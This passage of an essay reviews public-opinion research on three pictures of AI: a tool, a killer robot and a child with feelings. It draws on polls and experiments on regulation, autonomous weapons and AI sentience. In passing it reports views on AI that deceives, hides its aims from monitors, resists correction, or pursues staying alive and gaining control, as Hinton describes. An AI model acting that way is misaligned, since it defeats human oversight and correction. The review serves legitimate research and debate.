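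Frequent use seems to affect whom people trust. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked whose judgement on AI regulation people would trust more, that of an AI company's chief executive or that of their member of Congress. The public preferred the member of Congress by 34 percent to 26, with 40 percent unsure. Daily users preferred the chief executive by 44 percent to 34. They were just as likely as the public to choose their member of Congress, but fewer were unsure and more chose the executive. A person can want regulation and still think an AI company understands the subject better than a politician.

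The Axios article *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reported a poll by the nonprofit Fathom in which nearly two thirds of Americans used AI at least weekly. Respondents wanted stronger oversight but disagreed about how far it should go.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also offer a scholarly version of the tool picture in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect large effects, but over decades, because businesses, laws and habits change slowly. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

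Their argument about misuse starts from a criminal who uses AI to write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. A marketer might also ask for a persuasive email, and the model has no way to distinguish the two. Refusing such requests would fail honest users, but fulfilling them would help criminals. The better defences are therefore email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which work whoever wrote the message.

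Narayanan and Kapoor support some regulation, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also want stronger social safety nets, and public funding for the arts and journalism from taxes on AI companies. Their main strategy is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover. Liability, which the folk version of the tool view naturally favours, plays a smaller part because it is often hard to prove what caused a harm and the fear of lawsuits can discourage development. They reject nonproliferation, or attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences or bans on models that anyone can download. They think this would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if a single safeguard failed. They worry much more about inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power than about an AI takeover, so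 their tool view leads them to share many of the worries of people who see AI as a weapon of companies.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) defines a government measure as extraordinary if it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these conditions a measure meets, the stronger its justification must be. Mandatory standards like those the AI Policy Institute's voters chose would arguably meet the first two. The public may want to ask more of toolmakers than the best-known defenders of the tool view do.

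The most detailed criticism came from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very fast. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they objected that the boldest users set the speed of adoption. Hospitals still lacked a good AI tool for detecting sepsis, but 76 percent of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The forecasters also argued that monitoring and other controls would fail against a system far more capable than its guards. They drew a comparison with spy agencies, which check their own agents' loyalty instead of relying on good passwords alone.

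The two sides also disagree about which risks deserve attention. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in their sense, because no measurement will settle it. The AI Futures Project replied that estimates of nuclear war are just as disputed, citing the forecasting site Metaculus, where a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 percent or less and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. It added that people had dismissed a COVID pandemic as speculative in early 2020.

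Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025, in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that this criticism mostly did not address their position. They wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside it, in laws and institutions. Ten months later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was more cautious, calling the framework correct unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This is a real concession, because the AI Futures Project names self-improvement as its biggest disagreement with the pair. Narayanan still denied that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

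Other critics accept parts of the argument. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised the essay and thought it fitted the economic evidence, then asked what would follow if it were wrong. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) supports some of the same policies for the opposite reason, arguing that because AI is abnormal, a country takes a greater risk if it slows its defences while its adversaries press on. So even specialists cannot infer a policy just from whether AI is a normal tool. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, objected to the word "normal" itself.

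### Goals and instruments

In the technical argument about misalignment, an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend and, if it is capable enough, resists correction. People who see AI as a tool can imagine a careless user or a careless manufacturer, but not a tool with goals of its own. They will probably interpret the argument as describing one of two faults they already know, bad instructions or a defective product.

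Narayanan and Kapoor do this knowingly. They accept that leading models have shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, that developers should find in testing. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, which might ignore traffic laws or steal. They argue that its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. The AI Futures Project thinks such safeguards will fail against a system that hides its aims until it is powerful.

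Researchers do not seem to have measured how members of the public picture AI and then given them the argument, so it is unclear whether seeing AI as a tool makes people less receptive. The indirect evidence is mixed. One Elon respondent, who seems unlikely to be receptive, wrote that anyone who thinks AI is more than algorithms and data needs mental help. Frequent use may also give people unearned confidence. In the Rutgers survey, 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, but they judged only 49 percent of 12 factual statements correctly, compared with 48 percent for the public as a whole.

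However, 86 percent of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Power drills have off switches too, so a person can support this safeguard without believing that AI wants anything. Agreeing with a statement in a poll is also easy, and the institute did not ask people to weigh the off switch against any drawbacks.

Experts have more trouble agreeing on what the dispute is about than hearing the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had read the AI Futures Project's objections about forecasting and persuasion several times and still could not tell where the two sides disagreed. They had held eight to ten moderated conversations in a year and found these went better, partly because people find it easier to ask stupid questions there.

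## AI as a killer robot, in the debate over autonomous weapons

The killer robot is a physical machine that picks out a person and kills them. Most people know it from films, above all *The Terminator*, but it has a close counterpart in real weapons, which diplomats call lethal autonomous weapon systems. Once launched, these weapons select and attack targets without further human input. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Algorithmic Aversion?* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a flying munition that searches for enemy radar and dives into it. Its operators cannot stop it once it has found a target. A remotely piloted drone does not count, even if software helps to fly and land it, because a person still chooses what to hit.

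The natural remedy is a treaty that bans such weapons or requires a human to make the decision to kill. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began to press for one in 2013, and by early 2021 it had 172 member organisations in 65 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). Such a treaty would not limit how a lab trains a chatbot or determine what tests a new model has to pass. Nearly all of the many polls and experiments on killer robots are about a class of weapons, not AI models.

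### Surveys of opposition

Public opinion has an unusual legal role in this debate because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that forbids methods of warfare contrary to the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, cited the clause in 2012 when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans through YouGov to find out whether the public was as opposed as the group claimed.

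Carpenter reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that 55 percent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, including nearly 40 percent who were strongly opposed, while 26 percent were in favour and 18 percent were unsure. Fifty-three percent supported the new campaign for a ban.

Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers, and many of those who were unsure leaned towards caution. One saw "too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." Another expected good ideas to end up in the hands of corrupt or dangerous people. A third thought the weapons were dangerous enough with a human in control. Only the first mentioned the Terminator, and only after mentioning error. Opposition to autonomous weapons is therefore weak evidence that someone pictures AI as a killer robot.

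Supporters most often said that the weapons would protect American troops. Yet Carpenter found that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. The finding for active-duty troops is unreliable because a representative sample of 1,000 people probably includes fewer than a dozen of them.

The survey also tested the effect of the campaign's name. Gregory McNeal, writing for Forbes, had accused campaigners of using the words "killer robots" as a scare tactic. Carpenter asked half the respondents about "lethal robots" and the other half a drier question about robotic weapons. The survey's second question described the campaign as one to either stop killer robots or ban fully autonomous weapons. Carpenter wrote in a later post on Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference, and concluded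 that people are frightened by the weapons themselves and not by the label.

With 500 people in each half, chance can produce a gap of about six points, so the test could have missed a small effect like the one in the later experiments on crime metaphors. Both versions also described a machine that takes over the decision to kill, so both groups may have imagined the same robot. Still, the result shows that the nickname adds little once people have read the description. Campaigners told Carpenter that they chose it mainly to attract the media.

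Later polls found similar levels of opposition in other countries. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reported a 2018 poll whose question explained that, unlike with current drones, no human would select the targets. The campaign paid for that poll, and Ipsos repeated it in December 2020 with nearly the same overall result (62 percent opposed, 21 percent in favour). But results in some countries changed a great deal compared with the country figures published by Stop Killer Robots.

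| Country | Opposed in 2018 (%) | Opposed in 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 46 | 62 |
| Israel | 41 | 53 |
| United States | 52 | 55 |
| Great Britain | 54 | 56 |
| Italy | 58 | 59 |
| China | 60 | 53 |

Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 Brazilians in 2018, so chance cannot explain a 16-point rise. Either Brazilian opinion shifted sharply or the makeup of the online panel changed. A figure for one country in one year is less reliable than the worldwide average.

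Other polls asked directly about a ban. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that 73 percent of respondents in ten European Union countries told YouGov in October 2019 that their government should work towards one. Open Roboethics Initiative (2015) found 67 percent in favour of an international ban, though its sample did not represent any population. In the same survey, 60 percent said that if they were the target, they would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon than by an autonomous one.

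Young people are less opposed to autonomous weapons. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* reports on a 2017 poll in which 41 percent of Americans under 35 supported using them, compared with 28 percent of those aged 50 to 64.

### Horowitz and Carpenter on context

All of these polls asked about autonomous weapons in general, without saying what they would be for. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked Americans a version of Carpenter's question and got a similar answer, with 48 percent opposed, 38 percent in favour and 15 percent unsure. He then randomly gave other respondents a scenario. Some read that the weapons would protect American troops, and others that they were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more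 necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

Carpenter soon replied on Duck of Minerva with three objections. The first was that anyone who wants to know what the public thinks should not prompt it. Horowitz, Carpenter argued, would have objected if a researcher had first described robots that turned on their masters. The second was that the scenarios mentioned advantages such as safer troops but never dead civilians or a greater likelihood of war, which Carpenter's respondents had worried about unprompted. The third was that the experiment measured when people will set aside a moral view for practical reasons, which does not show that they lack the view. Many Americans become more willing to accept torture when a pollster describes a ticking bomb, but most still opposed it throughout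 George W. Bush's presidency.

Horowitz, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, answered that the experiment tested whether opinion could move and was never meant to measure the public conscience. Opinion that moves so easily is weak evidence for any claim about what humanity's conscience dictates. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their first answer may hardly be an opinion. When the issue becomes important, politicians and generals will supply the context that a plain question leaves out. Horowitz added that plain questions are biased too, since a person who dislikes all weapons will also object to autonomous ones. In reply to the criticism that the scenarios were one-sided, Horowitz noted that one group had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. Horowitz did not include a scenario in which they were worse,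 because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them and only the strength of that opposition needed testing.

Carpenter and Horowitz both found more opposition than support when they asked a plain question, and both accept that context changes the answers. They differ over which answer ought to count. For a lawyer citing the Martens Clause, the unprompted answers Carpenter collected and the reasons behind them are closer to what the clause refers to. Horowitz's design is more useful for predicting whether support for a ban would survive a public argument, although it tested only arguments for the weapons, and a real campaign would also include arguments against them.

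Ten years later, Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found support for both sides in two large American surveys. Moral conviction about autonomous weapons is common, as Carpenter had argued. But opponents' reasons vary, and some people's attitudes depend on results, especially on whether the weapons would protect civilians.

### Science fiction

Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, wondered whether anyone would fear such machines if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018) quotes him and thinks science fiction has influenced the public. If so, people may support a ban because of fiction rather than what they know about weapons.

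In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects people's views on autonomous weapons. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and television series, several of them with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. A random half saw the list before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that they would have fictional robots in mind when they answered, and the other half saw it afterwards.

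Neither thinking about the films first nor the words "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and more so if they had seen the list of films first, but this was true only of the most devoted viewers. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their views. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans' opposition comes mostly from real fears about the weapons.

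The study has the same sample size and the same test of the label as Carpenter's 2013 survey, so it is probably a fuller analysis of the same answers, not independent confirmation of the earlier result. Ticking off film titles also exposes people to far less science fiction than twenty years of watching it. Fans differed from everyone else, but people chose what they watched, and the fans may have had other reasons to distrust armed machines. Still, the study does not support the claim that scary stories created the public's opposition.

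Several studies of other technologies found the opposite relationship. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of therapeutic cloning (Nisbet and Goidel, 2007), artificial intelligence (Brewer and colleagues, 2022), gene editing (Eichmeier and colleagues, 2023) and robotic space probes (Bingaman and colleagues, 2024). Kirby (2009) suggests that this is because films show a technology working, which can make people want it even when the film is frightening. *The Lawnmower Man*, a horror film from 1992, helped create enthusiasm for virtual reality. The four studies have the same weakness as Young and Carpenter's, because people who already like new technology probably watch more science fiction.

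The findings are compatible if viewers learn different things about different machines. A fan of *Star Trek* may look forward to a talking computer and still oppose armed robots. In that case, a taste for science fiction would not make people afraid of AI in general, and the 8 percent of Americans who think first of robots or science fiction need not all be picturing killer robots.

### Two drones and a village

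Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka studied why people oppose autonomous weapons. They tested three objections common in the diplomatic debate: that the weapons will hit the wrong people, that nobody will be responsible when they do, and that death by algorithm violates human dignity. Technical progress could answer the first objection, but not the third. The difference matters for the law because a person who worries only about errors might be satisfied by a strict accuracy standard, while a person who thinks machines should never decide to kill wants a ban.

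In June 2022, 999 American adults recruited through Prolific read about a United Nations mission against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. The mission had found a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could send either a drone whose human pilot chose the target or a drone whose computer program did. Respondents said which drone they preferred. One group read nothing more. A second read that earlier operations had shown both drones to be equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. A third read the same, and also that officers in the chain of command would be held to account for unlawful deaths. One of the last two groups read that the human-piloted drone made somewhat more of these mistakes, and the other read that it made many more.

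Without further information, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone. The researchers reported the other results as odds ratios, where the odds are the share of people who choose an option divided by the share who do not. Telling people that the risks were equal doubled the odds of preferring the drone from about 0.075 to 0.15, which is a share of about 13 percent. Telling them that the human pilot was somewhat more likely to make a mistake multiplied the odds by a further ten, to about 1.5, or roughly 60 percent. The larger difference in risk brought the share to about 66 percent, which was not significantly higher.

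People who read nothing about accuracy seem to have assumed that the autonomous drone was less accurate. When the researchers asked 300 other Americans to estimate the risk of misidentifying a target, the average guess was around 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. But this assumption can't fully explain the preference for human pilots, because even people who thought the risks were equal usually preferred the pilot. Around a third of respondents also still preferred the pilot after reading that the autonomous drone was much safer for civilians.

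The group that read about accountable officers was not detectably more supportive of the autonomous drone than the group that read only about equal risks. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. Few people mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, by contrast, 53 percent of opponents agreed that such weapons would be unaccountable. People evidently accept this argument when they read it, but few think of it themselves.

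To measure concern for dignity, the researchers surveyed the same people again a month later, and 836 responded. They said how far they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignified treatment, that only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and that an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity. Those who scored higher were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the relationship weakened when the drone was the more accurate option. In the survey of 1,037 people, 41 percent thought that being killed by a computer program was less ethical, while 71 percent saw no difference in dignity. The word "dignity" may not describe what bothers people. One respondent said that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands."

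Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka concluded that the public will come to support autonomous weapons if they turn out to be more accurate than soldiers, so campaigners for a ban should combine arguments about accidents with moral ones. The experiment probably exaggerates how easily this would happen, because respondents had to choose one of two drones, could not call off the strike, and had to take the accuracy figures as given. In a real war, governments and campaigners would dispute those figures. Someone who prefers the safer of two drones in one village could also still support a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

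The choice of insurgents as the enemy may also have affected the results, because people may approve of any weapon that kills terrorists. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in *Mind over Metal* (2026), varying both the risk of hitting the wrong people and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive than the others. The influence of accuracy on public opinion is therefore not limited to Americans or to wars on terrorists, although four countries are far from a sample of the whole world.

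### From weapons to AI in general

If people's views on AI were based on the image of a killer robot, their objections to killer robots should affect their views on other uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is the closest test of this. In January 2026, Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These included analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, identifying targets for air strikes, and running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

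The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the 1 to 7 scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. In the earlier Ipsos polls, by contrast, around six in ten people opposed autonomous weapons. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. A "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" sounds like protection, while the Ipsos polls described weapons that choose their own targets in war. Four years of fighting in Ukraine may also have changed some minds, especially in Europe.

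The survey also measured moral opposition to lethal autonomy, for example by asking whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. This opposition barely predicted support for the six uses taken together, while the perceived benefits of AI predicted it much better. With other factors held constant, each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for hawkishness and −0.01 for moral opposition. When Jungherr and colleagues analysed the autonomous defence system alone, moral opposition did predict lower support, but the effect of perceived benefits was still about four times as large. They had not preregistered this analysis.

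Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, including the autonomous system. The risk questions covered job losses, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people think that if a technology is dangerous, their own army should have it, or that a high risk score just means someone considers AI important. A simpler explanation is that some respondents choose high numbers whatever the question. That would also help explain why people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, when the researchers had expected them to be less supportive. Whatever the reason, people who fear AI do not necessarily want to keep it out of the army.

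None of this research measured support for regulating AI models. But if moral objections to killer robots hardly affect people's views on software that picks targets for air strikes, they are unlikely to affect views on licensing or testing chatbots much. Views on everyday AI may instead shape views on military AI. Jungherr and colleagues think people judge military AI partly by their everyday experience of AI, since few know anything about the military kind. But their survey was done at a single point in time, so it cannot show which opinion came first.

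The demand for a human decision is one part of the weapons debate that does resemble wider public opinion, since it also appears in answers to the Rutgers questions about parole and loans. Someone who wants a soldier to approve each strike and a judge to approve each release from prison may be applying the same principle. Researchers have not yet asked the same people both kinds of question to see whether the answers are correlated.

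The killer robot picture is a poor introduction to technical arguments about misalignment. An autonomous weapon that kills exactly the people its makers intended is not misaligned, and a misaligned system might do its damage entirely through software. Someone who expects the danger to come from an armed robot could support a ban on autonomous weapons and see nothing to worry about in a language model. However, the films may also prepare people for the idea of a machine that disobeys. The experiments on autonomous weapons do not settle this, because they gave people facts about drones and not arguments about how training can go wrong.

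No study in this debate appears to have linked the killer-robot picture to trust in labs. Jungherr and colleagues asked about trust in China, Russia and the United States, and found, for example, that Germans, Italians, Spaniards and Finns who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, studied trust in the systems and blame for drone operators. Researchers mostly left out AI companies, perhaps because in 2013 a robot weapon seemed a matter for armies and arms manufacturers. AI labs are now involved too, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued publicly over the limits Anthropic wanted to place on military use of its models. An opponent of killer robots might trust a lab more for insisting on such limits, or less for doing business with the military at all.

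## AI as a child that learns and may have feelings

People who picture AI as a child think that how it turns out depends on its upbringing. In their view, it learns from its makers and from the internet, so its makers are responsible for its behaviour, as parents are for a small child's. Some add that AI can suffer, or one day will, and that its makers owe it care. This comparison was uncommon among the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected, and people who used it trusted AI slightly less.

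A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others, and each gives them a reason to support different laws. Someone who thinks AI learns bad behaviour from bad data might want rules about training, or want developers to pay for the damage their systems do. Only someone who thinks AI can suffer has a reason to want a law that protects AI from people.

No study appears to have identified people who see AI as a child and then asked them about regulation, trust in labs or the argument about misalignment. The closest evidence comes from research on whether people think an AI can feel. That belief is only one part of seeing AI as a child, and people also hold it about dogs and adults.

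### Hinton's mothers and babies

In the best-known family metaphor in the debate about AI risk, humans are the children. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, proposed it in August 2025 at the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas. According to Fortune (2025), Hinton expects any clever AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, so he thinks humans who try to dominate it will probably lose. He wants developers to make AI care about people as a mother cares for her baby.

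News reports mostly shortened Hinton's idea to "maternal instincts", which leaves out his argument about control. As quoted in Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he was looking for a case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and could find only "a mother being controlled by her baby". By this analogy, humans would keep some control. But a baby controls its mother only in the sense that she responds when it cries, and she decides nearly everything else. Hinton also said of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." The Rutgers respondents who refused to let AI make the final decision on a loan or a parole case might not think being parented by AI is much better than being replaced by it.

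Entrepreneur reported that Hinton did not know how to build maternal instincts into AI. In 2025 he argued that most caring AI mothers would not want to remove the instinct, because they would not want people to die. In October 2026, at a science festival in Tenerife, he questioned whether the drive could survive in systems able to change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). The two positions may be compatible, since a system that cares about people has no reason to delete the instinct but could still lose it by accident while rewriting itself. Another report from the festival, ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), set the mother beside a tiger cub that grows up and devours the family that raised it, an image that combines the pictures of AI as a child and AI as a successor.

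Hinton has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. The article reports on a talk in Toronto in which he proposed making AI our mother instead of our executive assistant. A TechCentral.ie columnist objected that the metaphor is sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. The column also quotes Hinton as preferring a mother because "you can't fire your mother". Many voters may see this as a drawback, since most of those in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted a guaranteed off switch. Nobody seems to have polled the public on Hinton's proposal itself.

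### An assistant called Corion

Stories about AI tend to combine autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) with sentience (the capacity to sense and feel). Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate their effects in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They first ran three pilot studies with 374 Americans in total. In the first, 124 people defined the two words, linking autonomy to independence and decision-making, and sentience to feeling, thinking and awareness. In the second, 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each. Their idea of sentience included free will and human-like intelligence as well as pain, pleasure and moods, so many people already think of a sentient AI as somewhat independent. The third pilot tested the experimental texts on another 150 people.

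The researchers then ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people. Participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. In the autonomous version, a cool breeze lowers the temperature of the room, and Corion turns itself on and decides to read about wind instead of doing maths. In the sentient version, Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content for a long time. In the comparison versions, it stays off or feels nothing. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped.

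Participants rated how much of a mind Corion had. They also answered questions about whether AI in general deserves respect and fair treatment, whether it may harm people, and whether they supported bans on advanced forms of it.

Experiment 1 (254 people) varied only autonomy. People who read about the autonomous Corion were more likely to see AI as harmful (d = 0.28) and to think it deserves good treatment (d = 0.44). Their support for bans was slightly higher (d = 0.12), but the difference was not statistically significant. Experiment 2 (256 people) varied only sentience, which raised perceived harm (d = 0.32) and support for bans (d = 0.30).

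The samples were too small to show that an AI's feelings affect policy views and its independence does not, although the results together seem to point that way. Each d has a standard error of about 0.13, so the gap between 0.30 and 0.12 is about the size of its own standard error and could easily be due to chance. People who read that Corion had feelings also rated it as far more autonomous (d = 1.64), even though the text contained nothing about autonomy, so some of their fear may have been fear of an independent machine.

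In Experiment 3, 741 people read texts saying whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. The texts covered all four combinations. Experiment 4 repeated this with 1,451 people but left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case people already understood these words differently. For both experiments, Pauketat and colleagues report F, a statistic that compares the differences between groups with the spread of answers within them. If the two halves of a sample are about equal in size, the size of d is roughly 2 × √(F/N), where N is the number of people. For the effect of sentience on support for bans in Experiment 3, F was 4.39, so the size of d is about 2 × √(4.39/741) ≈ 0.15. Its sign is negative because sentience lowered support. The table gives all the results on harm and bans as d, with an asterisk for those that were statistically significant.

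| Experiment | Capacity varied | Effect on perceived harm | Effect on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | Autonomy | 0.28* | 0.12 |
| 2 (256 people) | Sentience | 0.32* | 0.30* |
| 3 (741 people) | Autonomy | 0.24* | none detected |
| 3 (741 people) | Sentience | none detected | −0.15* |
| 4 (1,451 people) | Autonomy | 0.11* | none detected |
| 4 (1,451 people) | Sentience | none detected | none detected |

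Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in every experiment, though the effect shrank as the samples grew, and it never detectably changed support for bans. Sentience raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in another and did not change it in the remaining one. The average of these three effects, weighted by sample size, is almost zero. The effects in Experiments 2 and 3 differ by about three standard errors, too much to attribute to chance, so something about the experiments must have differed.

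Pauketat and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, when the news about AI had changed. It also explicitly separated sentience from autonomy, which may have stopped people from assuming that a sentient AI is autonomous and therefore threatening. The second explanation fits the results on harm well but the results on bans less well. Autonomy did not raise support for bans in any experiment, so inferring autonomy from sentience should not have raised it in Experiment 2.

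In a meta-analysis of their experiments, the researchers also found that sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy (d = 0.90 and 0.70). These averages pool 42 effects on seven outcomes. Only six of the effects concern bans, and most of the rest concern how much mind people saw in Corion or how well they thought AI should be treated. Some effects are very large because people were rating what they had just been told, such as the effect of calling Corion autonomous on ratings of its autonomy (d = 3.20 in Experiment 1). Leaving out the ratings of autonomy and sentience gave consistent results, but the pooled averages are still almost uninformative about policy views.

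### What the question about bans measures

The measure of policy views averages the answers to three questions about banning advanced forms of AI. One proposes a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with an office assistant. Another proposes a ban on developing sentience in AI. A person who has just read about Corion enjoying a breeze may find that ban more urgent, or may think it comes too late and Corion now deserves protection. Leaving out the sentience question did not change the results, so that question alone cannot explain the inconsistency.

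The three questions also cover only bans, so people had no way to say that they wanted Corion's maker to test it, insure it or treat it decently. Those measures fit the picture of AI as a child better than a ban does. Answers to the three questions were also very consistent (a reliability coefficient of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect consistency), so the average probably reflects people's general attitude to AI, which a page about one invented assistant is unlikely to change much.

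People who perceived more harm tended to support bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Autonomy raised perceived harm by only about 0.16 on average, so support for bans would have risen by only about 0.08 even if perceived harm affected policy views as strongly as the correlations suggest. Even Experiment 4 was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, so the experiments do not rule out a small effect of autonomy on support for bans.

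The evidence better supported the part of the child picture that concerns care. Describing an AI as sentient made people more likely to say that AI deserves respect and fair treatment, although the effect on one of the two measures narrowly missed statistical significance in Experiment 2. Autonomy had a similar but generally smaller effect. In Experiments 3 and 4, people were least concerned about how others treat AI when Corion had neither sentience nor autonomy, and having both raised their concern little or no more than having one. Being told that an AI has feelings seems to make people want to treat AI better without consistently changing whether they want to ban it.

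### Do people believe that AI has feelings?

Participants in the experiments were told that Corion could feel. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers what they believed about real systems (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined an AI as having subjective experience if it perceives the world from its own perspective and has feelings such as pleasure and pain.

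The public's median estimate of the chance that such an AI already existed was 5 percent, rising to 30 percent by 2034 and 60 percent by 2100. AI researchers' median estimates were 1, 25 and 70 percent. Opinions varied widely. A quarter of the public put the chance by 2100 below 24 percent, and another quarter put it above 95 percent.

The answers also depended on wording. Before they read the full definition, 18 percent of the public said AI was already more likely than not to have experiences that "feel like something from a single point of view". Only 5 percent said the same of emotions, and 52 percent thought AI would never have them. A poll that asks about emotions may therefore get far fewer yes answers than one that asks about experience. These figures are from 2024, and people have since had much more contact with chatbots that hold conversations and express sympathy. In the same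 survey, 68 percent of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to do a therapist's job as well as a skilled human. People who now confide in a chatbot may conclude that it has feelings, or that a therapist doesn't need them.

Dreksler and colleagues then asked how society should treat an AI if people were confident that it had subjective experience. About 340 members of the public answered each question.

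| If it had subjective experience, an AI should... | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| be accountable for its own actions | 77 | 10 |
| receive care and protection, as pets do | 55 | 24 |
| receive the same respect as people | 49 | 33 |
| have legal protection from harm | 48 | 28 |
| act freely, outside others' control | 33 | 51 |

Some of these answers fit the view of AI as a child, since many people would protect an AI with feelings without letting it run its own life. But parents are held responsible for what a small child does, whereas 77 percent of the public would hold the AI itself accountable. The survey did not ask whether developers should share the blame, so this is not evidence that people would excuse them.

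Public concern for AI with subjective experience was also modest. Forty-three percent agreed that society should protect the welfare of such systems for their own sake, compared with 22 percent for AI without subjective experience, 49 percent for business corporations and 91 percent for animals.

### Fear of a feeling AI, and care for it

Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14 percent disagreed. This might explain why 66 percent wanted governments to regulate such systems now, and why 85 percent wanted developers to introduce safeguards now. But the questions did not specify whom these measures should protect, and Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the support came from fear of AI and how much from concern for it.

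People were more divided over bans. Forty-one percent thought developers should never build AI with subjective experience, but only 31 percent thought governments should ban it. Among AI researchers, the figures were 17 and 15 percent. By contrast, Anthis and colleagues had earlier found majority support for a ban on "sentient" AI. Dreksler and colleagues asked about "subjective experience", a more technical phrase that may sound less alarming, and surveyed people at a different time.

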